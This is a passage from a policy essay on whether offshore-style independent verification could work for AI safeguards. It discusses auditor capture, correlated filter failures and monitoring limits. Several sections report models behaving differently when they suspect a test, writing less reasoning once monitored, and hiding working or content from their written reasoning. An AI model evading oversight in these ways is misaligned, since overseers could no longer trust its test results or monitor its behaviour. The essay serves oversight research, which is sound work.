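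How much a clean test result proves depends on how often the model acted on a suspicion of being tested. Suppose a verifier runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. Suppose also that runs in which the model acted on such a suspicion are worthless as evidence. If they made up 43% of the total, 570 runs remain and the limit rises to about 0.5%. If they made up 96%, only 40 remain and the limit is 7.5%. The 96% figure is far too pessimistic for Mythos 5.2, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, but a verifier has no measured number to use instead.

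Most safeguards don't have this problem. Password checks, caps on outgoing data and classifiers that only score text have no aims to conceal, so a verifier can test them much as it would test a valve. The exception is a monitor that relies on what a model writes about its own reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

The best way to verify the model's own dispositions is to test directly whether it behaves the same when a test is obvious and when it is not. cheema calls this property "evaluation invariance", and Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude. A verifier could run each task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as many of them removed as possible. If the model misbehaved in 1% of the obvious tests and 6% of the realistic ones, the verifier would have clear evidence of inconsistency.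 If both rates were 1%, the result would be reassuring but much weaker evidence, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

### Versions last weeks, not decades

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced their successors 69 days later, on 9 November. At that pace, a verifier who came once a year would examine about one version in five, and about 26 versions would be released in the five years allowed between full reviews of an offshore safety case.

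The safeguards also change. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Fable 5.1's cyber filters were meant to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that any user could now have the model search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also adjusted the filters to stop fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Both changes may well have been sensible, but a verifier's test results for the old filters would no longer have described the new ones.

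Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the model, the software around it, or the way people use it changes. Offshore rules would not catch changes in use. A developer with the offshore duty to refer material changes to the verifier would report a new filter, but might report nothing when customers started sending an old filter a kind of request it had never handled.

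Gradual change is a problem in heavy industry as well. Potter and Holroyd cite the Texas City oil refinery accident as a case of "creeping change", in which risk built up without the organisation recognising it. They also found that offshore verifiers did not always have up-to-date knowledge of how an installation's hazards related to the equipment they were checking. An AI verifier would face the same difficulty and have much less time to update its knowledge.

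Brundage and colleagues would choose each check according to how fast the thing it covers changes. Auditors would assess governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, review a system after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest, such as settings. For a misuse filter, the verifier's own program could send the agreed harmless test phrase through every listed route once an hour. As with the riser valve, a fault would on average go unnoticed for half the interval between checks, which is 30 minutes here and about 45 days with a quarterly visit. The gap in Anthropic's filters on contractor conversations lasted about eleven months. An hourly test would have exposed it on the first day if somebody had listed the contractor route.

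The hourly signal shows only that the filter is running. Attack exercises are still needed to test its strength, and they take longer, so a verifier might have a current result for coverage and a month-old result for strength. An honest verifier would report the date of each result.

Requiring the verifier to approve every change could also make the public less safe. A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak should fix the filter immediately, without waiting for approval. The verification scheme could allow this and mark the earlier finding as expired until someone has tested the repair.

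Some checks also need to start before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems. Offshore verification already starts at the design stage. The offshore method would need a new timetable and much more automation to keep up with AI development, but the idea of checking a safeguard against a written standard still holds.

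### A short record of failures

Offshore verifiers know roughly what to look for because thousands of past tests have shown which parts usually fail. The record for AI safeguards is short, and even its size is uncertain, because their failures can be harder to detect than a fire pump's failure to start. Anthropic did not find the fourth of its four incidents, which dated from January 2026, until August, and its wider search then left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

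Known incidents are hard to turn into a rate. All four of Anthropic's happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, with the same mistake in the internet connection, so they are closer to one failure with four consequences than to four independent failures. In AISI's exercise, nine of 43 runs (21%) were bad. If the runs were independent, the true rate was probably between 11% and 35%. But that range covers only one model with its cyber safeguards off, on one exercise with internet access, so a verifier can't use it to estimate the rate in ordinary conditions.

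A few incidents can therefore change a company's risk estimate considerably, so the estimate can't yet serve as a pass mark. In the system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

The offshore industry also began without a good record. Potter and Holroyd say that North Sea designers first used an approach from the Gulf of Mexico without properly understanding how the two environments differed, and too many structures suffered fatigue failures, in which repeated loading cracks the metal. In 1980 the floating installation *Alexander Kielland* lost a critical structural member, tilted almost immediately and turned over about 20 minutes later. Certifying authorities had to consider guidance that was at first meant to fill gaps of this kind, and the research behind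 it took time. Even after the guidance was in place, checkers found a floating installation operating without the leak detection that would have revealed cracks right through its critical members.

This history supports starting outside verification before engineers understand every way a system can fail, because the checks can help build the record of failures. Offshore verifiers' findings now serve as early warnings that companies share voluntarily across the industry. But no verifier in the 1970s could have checked a structure against a cause of fatigue that nobody yet understood, and an AI verifier has the same limitation today.

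### Looking inside the model

When test results leave doubts about a valve, an engineer can take it apart. The easiest equivalent for a model is to read the reasoning it writes before acting, but this is becoming less informative. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in normal use.

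In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

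If written reasoning becomes less useful, a verifier might turn to the model's internal activity. A model processes words as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers have tried for years to work out what these represent. Their earlier tools produced complicated outputs that needed further interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences, so a verifier without years of training in the field could at least read them.

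Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating networks' workings into text has gone better and now supports monitors that Anthropic runs on live systems. A readable translation can still be inaccurate, however, and the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which the team could measure its progress.

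A verifier can still use these tools to find leads. If the translated activity suggests that a model regarded a scenario as fake, the verifier can build a more convincing scenario and run it again. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood", so a scan that finds nothing suspicious can't support a pass. Anthropic's 43% figure for test awareness also came from interpretability tools, so it should be treated with the same caution.

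These tools may also stop improving relative to the models. In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts from developers, government, charities and universities. It examines five sources of information about a model, including its behaviour, its written reasoning and its internal activity, and describes ways each could degrade. Offshore engineers don't have a comparable problem, since next year's valves will be no harder to open up and inspect than this year's.

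### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by pointing to the others behind it. Suppose a developer places two filters one after the other, and each misses 5% of prohibited requests. If their misses are unrelated, the second filter misses 5% of whatever gets past the first:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Now suppose that half of each filter's misses are the same requests, perhaps because the developer trained both filters on the same examples. These shared misses make up 2.5% of all prohibited requests, and every one gets through. Each filter also has misses of its own, equal to another 2.5% of all requests. Among the 97.5% of requests outside the shared group, that is a rate of 0.025 / 0.975. If these other misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both filters is

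0.025 + 0.975 × (0.025 / 0.975)² ≈ 0.0256, or about 2.6%

Out of 100,000 prohibited requests, about 2,560 would get through instead of 250. Even if the filters share only a tenth of their misses, the combined miss rate is 0.7%, nearly three times the rate for unrelated filters. In the first case, adding a third filter with the same weakness can't bring the combined miss rate below 2.5%, however well it catches everything else.

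Reliability engineers know this problem well and call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor. With AI filters, attackers also search for the shared weakness. The 2.6% applies to a fixed set of requests, but someone who discovers a type of request that both filters miss can send only requests of that type.

If a verifier gave both filters the same 1,000 prohibited requests, about 26 would get past both in the second case, compared with two or three if the misses were unrelated. A verifier who tested the filters separately would correctly find a 5% miss rate for each. But multiplying those rates would give a combined miss rate of 0.25%, about a tenth of the true rate.

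This is one of the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn about, because the verifier judges each part correctly but misjudges the whole system. Anthropic's four incidents are also examples. It is standard to run hacking exercises with a model's cyber safeguards off, which is reasonable when the exercise is sealed off from the internet. A checker who looked only at the model's settings would have found them normal. The danger came from combining those settings with an unintended internet connection. Similarly, Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case into separate documents, such as one for pretraining alone, because the stages of development affect one another.

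Offshore protections can also fail together. Engineers often picture them as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another, so that a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. Potter and Holroyd caution that this picture can mislead when there is "common mode failure, or unforeseen linkages". A single fire might destroy a pump, the cable that powers it and the detector that should start it. In HSE's pilot project, the specialists usually met twice so that a facilitator could look for connections, sometimes in the gaps between disciplines, among problems they had found separately. A verifier who checks one element at a time is likely to miss such connections.

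Dependencies shared by several safeguards are probably harder to see in software. A pump and its cable appear on a drawing, but no drawing would show that two filters learned from the same examples, or that one flag could disable both blocking and logging, as one could at Anthropic. An AI verification scheme should therefore test several safeguards at once. The verifier could also ask the developer to list every setting, account and set of training data that two or more safeguards share, then switch one off in a test copy of the system and see what else stops working.

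### Which claims could a verifier still confirm?

Continuous checks, attacks by new testers and expiry dates would let auditors check many claims about AI safeguards, but the findings would cover less and stay valid for less time than most offshore findings. These methods wouldn't help with other claims. The examples below are illustrative, and their expiry conditions are suggestions.

| Claim | Possible check | How far the finding goes |
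|---|---|---|
| The filter scores every exchange on every listed route | Hourly test signals; comparison with an independent count of exchanges | Lapses when a route or setting changes |
| No universal jailbreak within 40 hours of skilled attack | A new attempt by people whose methods the developer has not seen | Applies to those attackers; lapses when the model or filter changes, or better attack tools appear |
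| Two filters together miss under 1% of a set of prohibited requests | Both filters tested on the same requests | Applies to requests of that kind; lapses when either filter changes |
| The model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test | Paired tests, with internal readings as leads | Can expose a difference, but cannot rule one out |
| The model will not pursue harmful aims of its own in any situation | None that covers the claim | Unverified |

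The last claim differs from the others because passing a test would not establish it even on the day of the test. Anthropic lists two of the reasons among the limitations in its August 2026 risk report: models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes, and their relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Testing more often would not solve either problem.

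A developer can sometimes replace such a claim with one about equipment. Instead of claiming that an AI agent would never try to copy itself out of the company, it could claim that an agent inside a specific network cannot send out more than one gigabyte a day. A verifier can try to break that limit without knowing anything about the agent's aims. The limit would not prevent other harm, such as hidden flaws in code that the agent writes for the company. The original claim would therefore stay on the register, marked "unverified", with the developer's evidence beside it.

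## Can a verifier stay independent of the firm that pays it?

A verifier that marks a safety claim "unverified" gives bad news to the company that pays it. Offshore duty holders choose and pay their own verifiers, and AI developers largely decide who may examine their models and on what terms. Both arrangements make capture more likely, where the verifier's judgement shifts towards the interests of the firm it checks. Even without lies or bribes, a verifier can test the easier items, accept a weak explanation or grade a serious fault as minor, and believe each time that it is being reasonable.

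### How the pressure works

Repeat business puts pressure on a verifier even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose a verifier earns a profit of £50,000 a year from one duty holder and expects to keep the contract for another ten years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract immediately by ten percentage points, it costs the verifier on average 0.1 × £500,000 = £50,000, a year's profit from the contract.

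A firm that chooses its own checker can shop around for a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that checkers then gain from a reputation for leniency, because it attracts other clients. Competition on price makes this worse. If both sides know in advance what the report will conclude, the checker who skips the measurements can charge the least. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

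Consulting for the firm it checks gives a verifier more income to lose, and may leave it checking its own advice. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Early in 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, speculated that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. By the end of that year, Enron had cut its reported profits since 1997 by almost $600 million and filed for bankruptcy.

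The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a cap on the share of a firm's income that can come from one client would not have prevented the problem. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, where the partners in charge of the audit worked.

People also move between audit firms and their clients. Enron's chief accounting officer, for example, had come from Andersen, its auditor. An auditor who hopes for a job with a client has a reason to please it, and one who used to work there may be judging a friend's decisions. Some psychologists argue that even honest auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

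The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its work certifying designs. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A House of Representatives committee published the figures after the crashes.

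Finally, a firm can control what the checker sees. It doesn't have to dismiss anyone, because it can simply share less next time.

### What the offshore rules cover

The 2015 regulations deal most thoroughly with people who would be checking their own work. The regulations' independence test would probably rule out an engineer in the position of the Boeing employees who checked their own employer's design.

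The duty holder must also write down its criteria for choosing a verifier, so the regulator can ask how much price mattered. Guidance for inspectors in HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, written for an earlier version of the rules, lists a verifier's lack of independence among the deficiencies that call for enforcement action.

The rules on verification place few limits on the commercial relationship between the verifier and the duty holder. They don't limit how much of its income a verifier may earn from one duty holder, how long it may serve, or when the duty holder may replace it. A verification company may sell the duty holder other services, as long as the people who verify an item have had no responsibility for it. A verifier's employee may take a job with the duty holder without a waiting period. The duty holder has to keep a record of any reservation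 the verifier raises, but it can invite other companies to bid when the verifier's contract ends.

The structure of the market gives verifiers some protection. Potter and Holroyd count four main verifiers of operating installations left after mergers and competition, so an unhappy duty holder has few alternatives. Each verifier can also have many clients. More than 25 duty holders have used verification software from Lloyd's Register, one of the four. A verifier with 25 clients paying equal fees would lose 4% of its income if one left.

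### What 30 verifiers said about themselves

In *Lloyd's Register Next-Generation Verifiers*, Nawaz, Matellini and colleagues surveyed thirty verifiers. They first identified ten factors that might affect verification, including the quality of performance standards, commercial constraints and communication with duty holders. They then wrote a questionnaire, tested it, and had two academics and two leaders of verification teams review it.

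Twenty-nine of the 30 (96.7%) said duty holders had no influence on which areas they inspected or what they reported. A majority also said commercial constraints such as cost and available time did not affect their surveys. If the 30 were a random sample, the true share reporting no influence could be from about 83% to almost 100%.

The verifiers were less positive about the material they worked with. Twenty-five agreed that performance standards and verification schemes matched the safety cases and used both qualitative and quantitative data, but the group tended to find these documents vague and unclear. Twenty-two disagreed that verification companies used a comprehensive method to review performance standards, and said the reviews relied heavily on experience. Duty holders seldom involved verifiers in risk assessments or investigations. The group had the least confidence in the duty holders'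 own assurance and in assessments of their maintenance systems.

The 96.7% figure is weak evidence that capture is rare. The verifiers were judging their own integrity, and answering "yes" would have come close to admitting misconduct. Three of the paper's five authors work for Lloyd's Register, which sells verification and published the study, and the paper also promotes the company's software. A verifier can also honestly report that no client has influenced them and still soften their reports because their employer wants to keep the contract. That pressure may come from the verifier's own manager, who decides how many days the job gets.

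On the other hand, checkers sometimes admit to pressure when asked, as many of Boeing's did. These 30 also criticised their own industry's methods, so they weren't simply defending it. But it is easier to say that your company needs a better review method than to admit that you went easy on a customer.

Their complaints may be better evidence about capture than their denials. If a standard requires a pump to deliver "adequate" water, a verifier can choose the generous reading without noticing any pressure to do so. A reviewer who relies on experience rather than a set method has similar freedom. Nawaz and colleagues also looked at five years of findings on deluge systems, which spray water on fires, at 20 installations. The same faults recurred, but verifiers had made only one recommendation at the highest level of severity. The paper suggests this may be because verification companies report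 their offshore surveys and onshore audits separately, so nobody adds up the findings, but reluctance to alarm a client would produce the same record.

Someone would have to repeat the verifiers' work to tell these explanations apart. Nobody appears to have done this offshore, but economists have done it for pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

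The scheme had more formal safeguards than offshore verification has. Auditors needed specified qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, the regulators, auditors and plants that Duflo and colleagues interviewed all agreed that the audits produced unreliable information. A full audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees (about $800), but plants paid about 24,000 on average. Some auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

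The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a reformed system, which ran for two years. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit with a small profit.
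- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

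Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated the auditors' readings at a sample of plants audited under the old system. The legal limit for particulates (tiny particles in smoke) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had put 93% of plants within that limit, but in the repeat readings 59% were above it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

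| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings in the same range, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the drop was not due to better auditors.

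Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than at the others. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

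Honest reports led to cleaner plants, but nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. When the regulator acted against plants at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered their power cut off over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

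The trial cannot establish which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Reported pollution in that group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, since a fixed fee does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor or secretly top up the fee, and nor do repeat readings help much if leniency still wins the next contract.

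Gujarat is an extreme case. Its auditors competed at prices too low to cover the work, and most of the harm from a false report fell on people outside the plant. An offshore duty holder whose shutdown valve fails may lose its own installation and crew, so it has a stronger reason to want the truth. Gujarat's audit reports also went straight to a regulator that could punish the plant, whereas an offshore verifier reports to the duty holder, which makes a harsh finding less damaging to the client. AI developers are probably somewhere between the two. They would suffer from a serious accident, but most victims of a biological attack would be outside the company.

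The limits in the Gujarat trial were exact numbers, and auditors responded by inventing readings just below them. A measurable standard lets a second checker prove that the first was wrong, even though it doesn't make the first one honest. Rechecking could also work offshore. If a riser valve must close within 60 seconds and three quarters of the recorded times fall between 45 and 60, the regulator could have someone else retime a random fifth of the valves.

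### AI evaluators need access more than fees

Brundage and colleagues report that organisations that assess AI are funded by a mixture of donations and payments from developers. An evaluator with enough donors can refuse a developer's money, but it can't evaluate an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Because developers take part voluntarily, an evaluator that publishes a damaging report may not get access to the next model. It may therefore avoid or soften certain findings without anyone asking it to. The need to keep developers' goodwill also affected the design of METR's four-company exercise.

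In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluated the safety of frontier AI full time. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. By comparison, Britain's offshore certifying authorities alone had the equivalent of 450 full-time staff in 1990.

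AI evaluators also have few potential clients. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within the 10% threshold, or seven to stay within the 15% threshold. An evaluator paid equally by the four companies in METR's exercise would get 25% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client.

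Scarcity gives evaluators some power too. Few can give a developer a credible opinion on deceptive behaviour or biological risk, and a respected evaluator that publicly quit would embarrass the developer. But this power is limited while developers can choose to have no outside evaluation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI do commit to independent evaluation, at least where they can find qualified evaluators.

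Confidential contracts can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Sometimes the public doesn't even learn who the evaluator was. Suppose ten evaluators review ten models and three of them reach critical conclusions. If developers keep two of the critical reviews private, only one of the eight public reports (12.5%) is critical, compared with 30% of all ten. The companies in METR's exercise had the right to withdraw silently, which could distort the record in the same way.

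Anthropic has since given METR's embedded team better terms, but it chose to do so, and another developer can decline to.

Movement of staff is hard to avoid in such a small field. Many experts in frontier AI have worked for the developers and still own shares in them, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Evaluators also have their own interests. Staff of METR and Apollo Research co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, and both organisations could gain from its call for more auditing, which is a reason to read its recommendations as critically as the Lloyd's Register survey.

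### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't leave auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. They recommended no particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Each remedy relieves only some of the pressures.

| Remedy | Pressure it relieves | Pressure it leaves |
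|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of fees, ties and contract terms | Hidden conflicts | The conflicts themselves |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job; loyalty to former colleagues | Fees and access |
| Limits on consulting | Fear of losing other income | Repeat audit work |
| Fees from a common pool | Direct dependence on the client's payments | The client's choice of auditor |
| Assigned auditors | Shopping for leniency | Secret payments; restricted access |
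| Payment by insurers | The wish to please the developer | The insurer's own interests |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and developers and evaluators could start immediately. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of evaluation organisations, already asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and rules out pay that depends on the result. OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. Everyone involved in Gujarat's audits knew that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator responded by giving them only a cursory review. Disclosure is still useful because readers can give a report's praise less weight if they know the developer could have vetoed it, and because people need to see the terms of an agreement before they can reform them.

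A long cooling-off period would stop an engineer from leaving a developer one month and auditing it the next. In a field this small, it could also exclude most of the people who understand the systems. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose letting a recent employee do a narrow technical task for the audit but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. The specialist could still influence the result, so the lead auditor would need enough expertise to question the specialist's work.

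Limits on consulting have been in use for longer. After Enron collapsed, US law restricted the other services that accounting firms could sell to the companies they audit. The objection to such limits is that advice is often the most useful thing a checker offers. Nawaz and colleagues describe offshore verifiers as "partners in safety management" and want them to share knowledge and help duty holders improve their own assurance. A verifier can still recommend in its report that a developer remove a faulty setting, but it has a conflict of interest if it sells the developer a new filter and then tests it.

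Pooled fees would stop an auditor's income from depending on a particular developer. For example, a 0.1% levy on developers with combined revenue of $10 billion would raise $10 million a year, enough for about ten audits at $1 million each. Whoever runs the pool could then control the auditors, however, and an industry body might keep the budget small. A fixed formula for the levy and an administrator outside the industry would address much of this risk. In the Gujarat trial, the researchers raised the money themselves. According to J-PAL, when the state adopted the reforms in 2015, it required plants to pay a fixed cost for their audits, and its software began assigning auditors at random so that neither the plant nor the regulator could choose them.

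Random assignment is harder in AI because it requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. A regulator looking for specialists in biological risk might have only two or three teams to choose from, and random selection could send one that has never seen the developer's systems. Assignment can still be useful without being random. The regulator could pick the most suitable team, keep it in place for several years so that it learns the systems, and bar the developer from dismissing it. Developers will also object to giving a stranger access to their secrets. They could be allowed to refuse one candidate for a stated security reason and to show the most sensitive material only on their own premises.

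Insurers seem well placed to pay for audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. This incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion and a catastrophe causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss, so it has more reason to pay for audits of common, moderate harms. Insurers have also been asking governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that covers none of the damage has no reason to pay for an audit. A government could require developers to carry insurance and specify what the audit must cover at a minimum. Insurers would then pay for checks on catastrophic risk that they might not otherwise have ordered.

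None of these arrangements detects a false report. Someone has to repeat the work to do that, and the expected penalty for a false report has to exceed the gain from leniency. In the earlier example, a harsh report cost the verifier £50,000. If there is a 20% chance that a second team will repeat a given test and expose a false result, the penalty has to be more than £50,000 / 0.2, or £250,000, to make leniency unprofitable. If the chance is 50%, the penalty has to be more than £100,000. Losing the right to audit anyone would cost most verifiers more than either sum.

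Repeat checks should be easier for software than for factory emissions. A plant's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, but a developer can store the version of a filter that the first evaluator tested, along with the requests and the results. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests if the developer were required to give it access. This works for measurements, such as the number of exchanges that a filter failed to score, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model has hidden aims, and a bonus for agreement would only encourage the second to copy the first.

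## Why do safety checks so often stay on paper?

Even a verifier with no reason to please anyone can end up checking little except paperwork. Reading a test record is cheaper than going offshore to watch the test, and a missing signature is easier to spot than a valve that would stick in a fire. A check stays on paper when the documents are in order but nobody has found out whether the equipment works. Offshore verification had been required by law for eight years when HSE began a large programme of inspections of both equipment and paperwork.

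### Key Programme 3

Low oil prices in the 1990s led companies to cut staff and maintenance, and in 2002 two people died as a direct result of deteriorating equipment. In Key Programme 3 (KP3), which ran from 2004 to 2007, inspectors from HSE's Offshore Division covered nearly 100 installations run by 33 duty holders, concentrating on how the companies maintained their safety-critical elements. *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* (Powell, 2008) gives the view of the division, which Powell headed.

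Each team had two specialists and a regulatory inspector. HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* explains that they graded every topic by colour. Red meant a major failing, amber an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and green compliance. White meant that nobody had tested the item or that there was no evidence, so untested items were not counted as compliant. The teams also graded tests of individual elements, such as shutdown valves and ventilation dampers. A red grade meant HSE was considering enforcement.

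Nearly 60% of the installations fell below the desired standard for the physical condition of their plant, according to the trade publication Offshore Technology. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) mentions backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, about 14 years of work for one full-time technician. Powell describes the main structures, and the main pipes and vessels that hold oil and gas, as reasonably well controlled, but valves and other secondary equipment as still in decline.

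Many performance standards were too generic to measure equipment against. Some companies used the same standard on all their installations even though the systems differed. The standards often lacked acceptance criteria, such as a maximum closing time for a valve, so managers onshore could not tell whether safety-critical elements met them.

Companies also did too few full-loop tests, which check everything from the detector to the valve. Suppose a shutdown loop has a detector, a control unit and a valve, and each develops 0.02 hidden faults a year. If technicians test the whole loop every year, each part has an average failure probability of 1%, and the loop about 3%. If they test only the valve every year and the other two parts go five years without a test, those parts average 5% each and the loop about 11%. In both cases, the valve's maintenance record could show a pass every year.

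Powell mildly advised companies to work better with verifiers and make more use of their skills. Richardson and Bowker are blunter and report that HSE concluded verification was not delivering the expected benefits. They suggest some reasons from their own consulting work. Some companies treated verification and performance standards as entirely separate activities. Others filled the space for a test with whatever maintenance routine they already had. On some installations, even finding a copy of the standards was hard because staff considered them a matter for the onshore office.

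When a standard is vague, even a conscientious verifier tends to rely on paperwork. The verifier cannot tell from watching a test whether the equipment passes, but can still confirm that a standard exists and that somebody signed the work order.

However, KP3 inspected the duty holders' maintenance and did not measure how many faults verifiers missed. A corroded valve could mean that the verifier had overlooked it or that the duty holder had ignored the verifier's report. Better verification methods would address only the first problem, because the second requires somebody to act on the reports.

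The ten drilling rigs that HSE inspected did better than production installations on nearly everything. Powell suggests this is because clients audit rigs before and during hire, owners lose revenue when a rig is not ready, and a well-kept rig sells for more. But the rigs did no better at maintaining safety-critical elements. The ventilation and doors of the temporary refuge, and the deluge systems, were a particular concern, and all of these had been issues at Piper Alpha. Commercial pressure seems to have kept the rigs working but done less for equipment that matters only in an emergency.

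### What changed afterwards

HSE's *KP3 Review* records that the British government asked HSE for a progress review on the twentieth anniversary of Piper Alpha. SHP reports that companies had dealt satisfactorily with all the original red grades by the time the results came out in July 2009. They had replaced old plant and repaired structures.

The standards had improved less. Energy Voice, an energy industry news outlet, quotes the review's finding that verifiers still had trouble with some elements because their standards "could not be measured effectively". The review also warned companies against relying too much on risk assessments that let them postpone repairs. Such an assessment can be reasonable for a week or two while a part is on order, but if a company keeps renewing it, the assessment replaces the repair.

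HSE raised concerns again in 2018, this time about stagnating safety performance, and then inspected how companies' leaders managed the risk of major accidents. SAFTENG's *Process Safety Leadership Assessment (UK’s HSE Energy Division)* reports that HSE inspected 13 production operators between January 2022 and May 2024 and carried out one more inspection in October 2024. HSE assigned no scores, so these inspections can't show whether the average installation was better or worse than in 2007. HSE (2025) found that companies had begun to cooperate much more on safety, but were also prepared to accept greater deterioration in their protection against major accidents instead of repairing it. Job cuts had also reduced skills and knowledge.

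HSE also warned about isolation, which means closing off a section of pipe and making it safe before a crew opens it. Isolation failures are one of the main causes of offshore oil and gas leaks. In HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), the inspector Scott Templeton says that "the problem is not the procedures on paper" but that people do not follow them. However, the paperwork also had faults, as electronic systems encouraged staff to copy and paste risk assessments and some drawings did not match the plant.

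Piper Alpha's first leak probably came from a maintenance job of this kind. Yet offshore lists of safety-critical elements leave out procedures, so a verifier could pass every item without seeing how a crew isolates a pipe.

### Following one hazard down the chain

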